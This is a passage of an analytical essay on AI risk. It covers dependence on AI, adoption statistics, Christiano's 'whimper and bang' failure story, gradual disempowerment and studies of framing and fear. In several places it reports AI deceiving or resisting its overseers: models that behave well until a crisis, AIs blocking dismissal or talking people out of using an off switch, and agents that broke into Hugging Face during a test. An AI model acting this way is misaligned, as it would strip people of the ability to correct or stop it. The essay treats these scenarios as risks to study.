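Keeping the system on can be the right choice. If it brings people a benefit of 40 a year and an expected harm of 20, it is worth having. But if the operator bears only a tenth of the harm, it will count the expected harm as 2 and keep the system running even in the early case. The rule also works badly for a harm that nobody could recover from, such as an AI takeover, because the loss would include every later year's benefits.

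If the operator learns that the yearly chance of harm is 5%, the expected harm rises to 50. That is still less than the 100 it would cost to switch the system off, so the system stays on. If the operator had kept enough trained staff to hold the cost of rebuilding at 2, switching off would cost 42 in total, and it would switch the system off. Keeping those staff would change the decision for any yearly chance of harm between 4.2% and 10%.

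The decision also depends on how far ahead the operator looks. At a 5% chance, switching off avoids an expected harm of 50 a year and gives up a benefit of 40 a year. The net gain is 10 a year, so it takes six years to recover the 60 spent on rebuilding. A manager who expects to leave in three years would keep the system on.

### The case that people will stay in control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to manage. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. They see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they object that both hopeful and fearful forecasts tend to treat it as something like a "separate species".

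In a podcast interview quoted in *AI normal technology* (2025), Narayanan said, "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself." It also depends on the environment in which people use the system, and people control that environment. An insurer's software, for example, can pay claims only because the insurer gave it access to a bank account. If Narayanan is right, the alien comparison is wrong from the start, because aliens would bring their power with them.

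Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps by which AI affects society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people or firms decide to use the products, and the use spreads until organisations and laws change to suit it. A chart of what the best models can do mostly measures the first step. Most of the delay comes after that step, and they argue that the benefits and risks do too.

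Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had put electric motors into buildings designed for something else. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, hired different workers and trained them differently.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways their makers do not foresee. A tool from the health software company Epic, designed to spot sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two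 thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection.

Gathering experience also takes time. Ajeya Cotra summarised Narayanan's reasons in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car has to drive in real traffic before its makers can learn from its failures, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects.

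Institutions can also limit automated systems from outside. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. These worked without anyone having to improve the trading programs themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power are external in this way, and that an AI could not escape them by improving its own design.

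In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. If the clinic had to switch off its models tomorrow, it would still have people who can read scans.

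The examples of factory electrification and stock market circuit breakers also show why slow adoption is only partly reassuring. Once an owner had rebuilt a factory around electric production lines, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding it again, so the reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity also made it hard to give up. Circuit breakers are practical because halting trading for a few minutes does little harm, but halting a hospital or a power grid would do far more.

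Adoption can also happen faster than people change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically with GPT-5 because ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, so millions of people started using a more capable system without deciding to.

The weakest part of the thesis is the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, running on a model that no customer was using. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting agents reach the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better external limits would have stopped them. But those limits would have to be inside the AI company, where neither customers nor most regulators can see whether they work. Narayanan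 and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### What the adoption figures measure

The main official source on American businesses' use of AI is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The share of firms reporting that they use AI rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% in December, but most of that increase probably comes from a change in the survey's wording. Until November, the survey asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 on the old question. At that rate, 9% would have become about 12% by December.

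AI use has grown steadily as measured by the new question. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at between 17% and 20% of firms from December to early May. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared what firms expected with what they did. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, which was very close to the actual figure. Firms now seem to know roughly how much AI they are about to adopt, which supports the idea that people can plan for this process.

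Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, the share rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, since large firms use AI more. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, some of them presumably without their employer's knowledge.

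The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 nations in May and June 2026. Almost nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. The survey included far more people from big companies than a typical sample of American firms would, and 36% of respondents worked at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Among organisations using AI, 44% were extending it across the whole enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. AI agents were less widespread. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the share of respondents using agents on a large scale at 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

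Most of these figures count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user, and few measure how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers were about a quarter more productive while using it. Use has grown since then.

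None of these surveys measures dependence, meaning what would happen if the AI stopped. McKinsey's question about earnings comes closest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, the same as the year before, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. A firm whose earnings have not changed because of AI may lose little by giving it up, which would put most firms in the early row of the table.

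But low earnings gains do not rule out dependence. If every law firm uses AI to write longer briefs, no firm gains an advantage, but any firm that stops using it falls behind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe such arms races in legal services and scientific research.

AI has taken over a larger share of the work in software than in any other field. In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how much of the engineers' work Claude replaced. Claude's share would be 80% if engineers who used to write 100 lines now wrote 20 and Claude wrote 80, which would replace most of their work. It would also be 80% if they still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 400, which would replace none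 of it. Anthropic's engineers could probably still write code by hand, but the company could hardly keep its present pace if they did.

A survey of dependence on AI would measure how many AI decisions nobody checks, how many employees could do their work without AI, and how long the business could run if its AI supplier's service failed. Until someone measures these things, the evidence supports only the conclusion that AI use is widespread but still shallow in most American firms, and deepest at the companies that build AI.

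### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how dependence on AI could end badly even if nothing dramatic happened along the way. He thought humanity might go out "with a whimper", and then perhaps "with a bang", and that failure would probably not take the form of a powerful, malicious AI catching its makers by surprise.

The slow, quiet kind of failure comes from giving AI goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, but trial and error works only on goals with results that are easy to measure. A police force that rewards its AI for lower reported crime may get less crime at first, and later get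 fewer reports because the system discourages victims from making them.

People would notice some of these failures and correct them, for instance by measuring crime differently. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to find and fix the problems, and that AI would also be pursuing a measurable goal. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. Some countries might severely restrict AI, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

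The sudden failure, or "bang", comes from AI systems that want influence. Developers keep the models that perform well, and a model that wants influence has a reason to perform well because doing so brings it more work and trust. Such systems would mostly be useful until so much depended on AI that people could not recover if many systems failed together, and then their behaviour would change. Christiano expected this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure could set off others. Military leaders might find that their orders were not carried out.

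He called this a correlated automation failure. Correlation makes simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose ten banks each run a system with a 1% chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model and any failure affects them all, the chance is 1%. A handful of companies build the best models, so many customers are likely to depend on systems with the same weaknesses.

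In Christiano's story, if companies quickly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one that persuades governments to pay to reduce their dependence on AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared large-scale delegation to AI to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. People would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees could block any attempt to dismiss them.

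Unlike an invasion, this path to disaster takes time. Christiano noted that the faster AI progresses, the less likely people are to have deployed it widely before things go wrong. In that case, the same problems would appear inside a laboratory. His recent estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year therefore makes this path seem less likely than it did in 2019. If AI arrives more slowly, developers have more time to learn from its failures, but society also has more time to become dependent on it.

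### Economy, culture and state

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors go further than Christiano, because their argument does not require an AI that seeks power. They describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence by handing functions to AI bit by bit. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. Nobody has seen how well the systems would serve people if they could run without it.

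A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all need wages, and because the customer has earned money too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human supervision of AI would lose business to rivals that did not.

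People might grow richer while controlling a smaller share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 90 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000, of which people control 200. They are more than twice as rich as before, but the share they control has fallen from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities became too expensive. Rising wages could be a misleading early sign, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

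Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas have needed human minds to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, recommend and respond to stories and arguments, and a harmful idea could eventually spread without human believers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it ended up in the training data of other companies' models, which take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

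States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is one reason governments extended education and political rights, and point out that states that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with AI would need its citizens' cooperation much less. An automated force might also have no one in it who could refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers can.

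One remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would preserve people's economic influence, but they would lose some of their political influence because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Better training of individual models would not stop this process, since every AI in this scenario could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Unlike an alien fleet, these AIs would not give people an enemy to resist. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process.

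### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in this argument. It examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption matters most for the economic part of the argument. If AI stopped improving when it could do 80% of today's tasks, people could move into the other 20%, and their work there might become more valuable because the automated tasks had become cheap. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, the outcome would depend on whether AI stopped improving before or after wages began to collapse.

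Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that human work would run out even if progress continued. Automation makes a task cheap, so people move to tasks machines do not yet do, including some that do not exist today. *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this does not make AI like earlier technologies. Past machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the thinking. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, moving to those tasks will not help for long, and evidence from before AI had this ability is a poor guide to what will happen.

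The political part also relies heavily on the example of oil states. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, but governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. These examples suggest that existing institutions can keep protecting people whose work the state does not need. They are weaker evidence about a world in which almost nobody's work is needed, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still depends on its citizens' labour and taxes.

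Dependence therefore seems likely to make AI safer than an alien invasion while people check its decisions, know how to do the work themselves and can stop using it. For most firms, the adoption figures are consistent with all three conditions. Dependence becomes more dangerous when many organisations rely on the same few models, and when those who decide whether to keep a system running do not bear the harm it might cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a gradual loss of control as a slow weakening of society that leaves it open to a critical event. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after AI is built, through how society integrates it and whether people's needs are met.

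Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Organisations could also measure their dependence directly, much as hospitals test their backup generators. An insurer could switch off its claims software for one day a year, see which claims its staff could still settle, and use the result to decide how many clerks to keep training.

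## Whether the invasion comparison makes people passive

Comparing AI to an alien invasion may make people passive by weakening their belief that they have a choice. Passivity here means being less willing to act on AI risk, or more convinced that action is useless. It matters because most ways of making AI safer work only if somebody decides to use them. For example, an insurer must believe it has a choice before it will switch off its claims software for a day to see what its clerks can still do.

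No published experiment seems to have tested whether the alien comparison makes people passive, so the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on frightening messages, metaphors and blame. On that evidence, the comparison probably does not make people less willing to act, but some of the alarm it causes does not lead to action because it gives them nothing to do.

### How a warning could discourage action

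If an alien fleet is on its way, the aliens have already made the decision that matters. People can build shelters or weapons, but they cannot regulate the shipbuilders or hire away their engineers. Someone who thinks of AI this way may prepare for its arrival, perhaps by saving money or learning a trade, and never ask whether a company should start its next training run.

The invasion comparison also leaves out the people who could choose differently. In 2026, OpenAI's staff decided whether to continue a test, and Illinois legislators decided whether AI companies need outside auditors.

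Preparation is worthwhile when *p × d × L* > *c*. An invasion story may raise a listener's estimates of the chance of arrival (*p*) and the loss (*L*) while lowering the estimate of how much preparation helps (*d*). Suppose someone puts the chance of dangerous AI at 10% and thinks preparation would cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points if it came. Preparation would then prevent disaster in 2% of cases. If a story about an alien fleet raises the first estimate to 30% but lowers the second to 5 points, preparation would prevent disaster in 1.5% of cases. The listener would then have slightly less reason to prepare, unless the story also made the loss seem larger.

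The reader of the 2014 article who thought humanity would already be lost in the alien case was making this objection, but in the online discussion that followed, people proposed spending the decades before the landing on building a friendly superintelligence. One suggested that it could threaten to use up much of the solar system's energy, so that the aliens would do better to leave humanity a share. These readers were unusual, but their replies show that a person can take the invasion comparison literally and still look for something to do.

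*The alien invasion of our own making* (Krattenmaker, October 2026) keeps the invasion comparison but makes people responsible for the invasion. According to the subtitle, they created the aliens and are now "letting them take over without a fight". Krattenmaker therefore uses the comparison to accuse people of passivity, which implies that they could resist. But a reader who has never trained a model may wonder what fighting would involve, and guilt shared by eight billion people doesn't give any particular person a reason to start.

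Describing AI as human-built can be just as discouraging. Some people argue that American companies must carry on because China will otherwise get there first. They treat powerful AI as certain to arrive and leave open only who builds it. Hinton told Kennedy that he was not convinced by this argument, which Anthropic uses to justify continuing work it calls dangerous. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa notes that Donald Trump also says the United States should not slow down, because Beijing would gain. Someone who accepts this argument may feel as helpless as someone waiting for an alien fleet, even though they know which companies are building AI. A survey that found widespread resignation about AI would therefore not show that talk of aliens had caused it.

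### The case for frightening people

The comparison was meant to make people less passive. The 2014 article mocked humanity's response to AI by likening it to telling approaching aliens that we'll leave the lights on. Hinton's version has the same purpose. He assumes that people would be frightened into acting if a telescope showed an alien fleet on its way, and he wants them to be as concerned about AI.

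On this view, calm descriptions are the dangerous ones, because people who hear that AI is arriving gradually, from companies with lawyers and safety teams, may conclude that somebody is taking care of it. It could also be right to frighten people simply because the danger is large. If Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction is anywhere near correct, anyone left relaxed by a description of AI has been misinformed.

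This is a good argument against calm descriptions, but it doesn't show that the warning should involve aliens. A description can be alarming and still mention the people who make AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that two companies were gambling with everyone's lives, which is at least as alarming as an alien fleet and makes clear whom to complain to. A calm description can also leave the makers out, as when someone calls AI a wave that everyone must learn to ride.

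Hinton has used several comparisons, and they differ a great deal in what they leave a listener to do.

| Comparison | Who causes the danger | What the listener could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alien fleet | The aliens | Prepare defences |
| Tiger cub | The owner who keeps it | Raise it well or give it up |
| Bus with a 10% chance of crashing | Whoever runs the bus | Refuse to board |
| Thalidomide | The companies that sold it | Demand tests before sale |

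*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the October 2026 Guardian interview in which Hinton used the bus example. Jensen Huang had complained that Hinton's estimate had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, and that a person who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on. This is a good reply to Huang, because people rightly avoid large risks they cannot calculate exactly. It is less helpful as a guide to action, since nobody can avoid a worldwide AI disaster by personally refusing to use a chatbot.

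Hinton said in the same interview that thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, taught people not to let companies release a product first and face lawsuits afterwards. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he wants an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would require AI companies to show good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Of the four comparisons, only this one includes a manufacturer that made a mistake and an institution that can prevent such mistakes.

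### What Hinton thinks people can do

The charge of passivity would be fairest against Hinton if he thought nothing could be done, and in 2025 he sometimes came close to saying so. That July he told One Decision that there was no chance of stopping AI development, and that the only hope was to work out how to make a superintelligent AI benevolent. He also rejected the usual fallback of a big off button, arguing that a more intelligent AI could talk the people in charge out of pressing it and might also be able to interfere with its machinery. As an example of what talk alone can do, he cited the attack on the US Capitol, which in his view Trump achieved without going there.

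Hinton's preferred solution was "AI mothers". He thinks that people cannot keep an AI submissive once it is smarter than they are, so developers should give it strong maternal instincts towards humans. He considers a mother and her child the only model we have of a more powerful being that cares for a weaker one. This is a research programme for specialists. Other listeners hear that AI cannot be stopped, that the off switch will not work, and that only a few laboratories could attempt the remedy.

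In autumn 2026 he called for measures that governments can take and voters can demand. One was the FDA-style authority. Another was an international body that would set standards for containing AI models that can hack and would record containment failures. According to Constantin, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter asking for this body. Unlike the FDA proposal, the letter's proposal would cover failures during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

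In November he went further. Kennedy places him in what she calls the "slow it down, fast" camp, but she quotes him asking whether to work for a safety-minded company in the hope that it wins or "just try and slow everything down anyway". According to 24 Chasa's account of the same interview, he insisted that the race should slow and that companies should not reach recursive self-improvement without strict rules. His firmest statement in his own words comes from CNN, where he said it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them, Tom's Guide reports.

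Taken literally, calling for a halt until people understand AI is very different from saying there is "no chance" of stopping, but the two can be consistent because the first is advice and the second is a forecast. A doctor may think a patient will never stop smoking and still tell him to stop. Hinton's argument that AI has too many good uses to stop was also about giving it up permanently, whereas a slower pace would only delay those uses.

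His other reason from 2025, that countries would not open their servers to inspection, is a bigger problem for his present advice. An agreement to slow down needs the same inspections as an agreement to stop, and possibly better ones, because it is harder to tell half speed from full speed than to tell whether work has stopped. Since then, companies have shown they can stop for a while. OpenAI paused most of its work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators inside the company. Neither step proves that rival countries could slow down together, but both make "no chance" look too strong for any pause at all.

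Hinton does not sound resigned. He told Kennedy that there is a significant chance of AI wiping people out, but that "we still have a lot of things we could do" to prevent it and people are not putting nearly enough effort into them. Still, forecasts by famous people can affect the outcomes they predict. A legislator who hears a Nobel laureate say that nobody can stop AI has one more reason to work on other bills, whatever else the laureate recommends.

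A specific proposal may also persuade people who are not persuaded by the fear. Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong, yet in the same podcast interview he said that AI companies that lack control of their models should not ship them. He and Hinton disagree about the chance of extinction but seem to agree on this.

### Who gets the blame

The charge that invasion talk hides AI's makers is partly about language. "The agents escaped" and "OpenAI ran the agents without monitoring them" can describe the same event, but OpenAI appears only in the second. Psychologists have tested whether such differences in wording affect blame.

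In three studies reported in *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky asked people to read about accidents and judge how much those involved were to blame and how much they should pay. Some read that Mrs Smith, reaching for a napkin, "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". Others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more, although both versions made clear that she caused the fire.

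Tonković and colleagues (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated two of the studies, following a plan they had published beforehand. They reproduced the results in English, but the results in Croatian were mixed, according to FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in a database of replications. Wording can therefore shift blame, but the effect may not occur in every language.

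Hinton's phrasing changed from a fleet that "is coming", where the aliens are the subject, to "we're creating alien beings", where people are. Fausey and Boroditsky's results suggest that English speakers would blame people more after hearing the newer phrase, although no one has checked this for AI, and "we" still does not name a company.

Other researchers have varied how much an AI sounds like a person or an independent actor. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, started from a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500. The auction house had called it "not the product of a human mind", although a Paris art collective had selected, printed and marketed it. In their main experiment, people recruited online read a description of AI art that presented the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist that acted by itself.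 The reported statistics imply about 320 participants.

When the AI was described as an artist, participants held it more responsible, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They held the human artist less responsible, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations, and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible by about the same amount. When they divided a sum of money, the human artist's share fell by about 0.6 standard deviations and the technologist's rose by about 0.5.

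In this experiment, describing the AI as independent led people to shift responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it. If the same were true of AI disasters, such descriptions would shift blame from the businesses that install AI to its developers, which is nearly the opposite of making people passive. However, Epstein and colleagues made the AI in the second version both act more independently and sound more human, so either change could explain the result. The experiment was also about art, and people may assign responsibility differently after a catastrophe.

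Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested a case closer to an AI accident. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people go to hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". In the other, a company designed the program, which generated a bad recommendation. The students rated each party's responsibility on a scale up to 100. Petersen and Almor analysed 122 answers after excluding 35 people who did not finish or could not recall the story.

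| Average responsibility | AI as an actor | AI as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages hardly differ, and students rated the company slightly more responsible when the AI was described as an actor. Yet Petersen and Almor conclude that this wording leads people to hold the company less responsible. They say the averages are uninformative because the ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so they rely on a statistical model that also accounts for each student's experience with AI. In that model, the wording affected the company's rating (*p* = 0.036), and the effect depended on experience.

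This result is fragile. The model's coefficients for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which suggests that the wording pushed beginners and more experienced students in different directions. That would explain why the effects cancel out in the averages, but it doesn't justify saying that the wording lowers the company's responsibility in general. The experiment was also too small to settle the matter, since the margin of error on the three-point difference between the company's averages runs from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher.

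Students in both versions of the study held the company more responsible than the AI or the patients. Similarly, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people in all three countries were willing to hold humans responsible for harm by AI systems they oversaw. However, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more. It adds that AIs are convenient targets because they do not bear the consequences of blame as people do.

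Petersen and Almor write that some companies have tried to make the legal argument that they are not responsible for what their AI tells people. They cite the case Air Canada lost over its chatbot.

In all these experiments, every version of every story includes the human who might be to blame, so readers can still identify that person after the wording changes. An invasion story leaves the makers out entirely. The experiments are therefore evidence of what happens when a speaker plays down a company's role, but much weaker evidence of how people respond to a warning that mentions no company. They do suggest that adding the company to the warning may be enough to restore most of the blame.

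### Fear with and without a remedy

Researchers have argued for decades about whether fear works in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw a frightening message would score higher than one who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

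Messages about a danger worked better when they showed it as severe and the audience as susceptible to it. They also worked better when they included "efficacy" statements, which tell people that they can do something about the danger and that it will help. The invasion comparison presents a danger as severe as any, to which everyone is susceptible, but it doesn't tell people anything they can do about it.

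The extended parallel process model predicts that this combination should fail badly. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) explains that the model distinguishes two responses to a threat. People who feel threatened try to control the danger if they feel able to act, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear, and may avoid the subject, reject the message or tell themselves that the danger is exaggerated. This is almost exactly the passivity at issue, and the model predicts that making the threat more frightening without offering a remedy would make it worse.

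The large review does not support the alarming part of this prediction. Dolores Albarracín, one of its researchers, said that there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, according to University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). On her reading, a frightening message without a remedy is weaker but still helps. An earlier review, of only six studies, found instead that threat had an effect only when people felt able to act, and that the effect was limited. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* discusses both reviews and calls the evidence mixed.

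Both reviews support giving people a remedy, but they disagree about what fear achieves by itself, which is what matters for the alien comparison. The larger review deserves more weight because it has far more data, so outright passivity seems unlikely to be the typical response. But some groups may respond badly even if the average across 248 samples doesn't show it, and probably few of those samples involved a warning about something as overwhelming as an invasion.

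People who change their minds also do not always change their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got the vaccine. In that study, a tetanus flipchart with a frightening message produced the same uptake as one without.

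AI is also a harder case than tetanus because protection depends on what other people do. Someone afraid of tetanus can get vaccinated this week and be protected whatever the neighbours do. Someone afraid of superintelligence can vote, write to a legislator, join a campaign or turn down a job, but none of this protects anyone unless many others do something similar. An efficacy statement about AI therefore has to persuade listeners that a group can succeed and that enough people will join it. Health campaigns seldom have to do this, so their results may overstate what a warning about AI would achieve.

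### Metaphors and headlines about doom

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city, which called crime a beast in one version and a virus in the other. People who read the beast version were more likely to want stronger policing, while those who read the virus version leaned more towards social reform. If one word can shift people's preferences like this, an extended comparison of AI to an alien fleet might lead them to think about defence and forget about regulation.

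Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They ran four experiments with similar reports, adding a version without a metaphor, and found no difference in policy preferences between people who read different metaphors. Metaphors may still matter, but this result makes the crime experiment a weak basis for claims about the alien comparison. In a later review, Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) caution that people are drawn to "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language" because the stakes in politics and advertising are so high.

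In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI itself to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, others reported its present harms, and others its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

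Hoes and Gilardi were testing a different claim, that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as bias and job losses. Still, their result makes it harder to believe that frightening stories about AI numb people, because numbed readers would be unlikely to report more concern. It also supports part of the complacency argument, since people who saw no such headlines were less concerned about catastrophe. The study cannot show whether concerned people did anything, and someone can be very worried but quite sure that nothing will help.

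### What would settle it

There also seems to be no reliable survey evidence on how many people hold that last combination of views in 2026. A question about worry does not measure it, so a useful survey would ask people whether they agree that nothing governments or citizens do will change how AI turns out and, separately, how dangerous they think AI is.

People's behaviour offers rough, mixed evidence. Voters have not been passive about AI infrastructure. Tom's Guide cites a count by Data Centers on the Ballot in which 37 measures to restrict data centres had won, compared with one in favour of expansion. Many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, water or noise rather than extinction, and nobody knows how many had ever heard AI compared to aliens. But the ballot gave them a specific action to take, which fits the research on efficacy.

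Investors reacted differently. Anthropic's chief executive had warned repeatedly that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, yet investors rushed to buy shares when the company went public. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Kennedy that it felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened. Kennedy thought he was partly joking. Taken seriously, his remark describes people who believe the warning, doubt that they can change the outcome and look after themselves instead. They are passive about AI risk even though they are busy investing, and their money helps speed up the development they fear.

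A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four equally frightening short warnings. Two would describe a superior civilization on its way to Earth, and two would describe companies building superintelligence. One warning of each kind would end with something people can do, such as supporting compulsory audits. Afterwards, participants would say whether they thought action was useless and choose whether to give part of their payment to a campaign or sign a letter to their representative. The choice would matter more than the answers because it requires them to give up money or effort.

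The test would have to be large. Suppose a remedy raises willingness to act by 0.2 standard deviations more after the company warning than after the alien one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups (each warning with and without the remedy), or just over 3,100 in all. That is about 25 times as many as Petersen and Almor had, but less than a third as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

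Speakers who like the alien comparison do not need to wait for the result. Nothing in the fear research suggests that offering a remedy weakens a warning, so they could mention the alien fleet and then say which companies are building the AI, which law would restrain them, and when the vote on it is.
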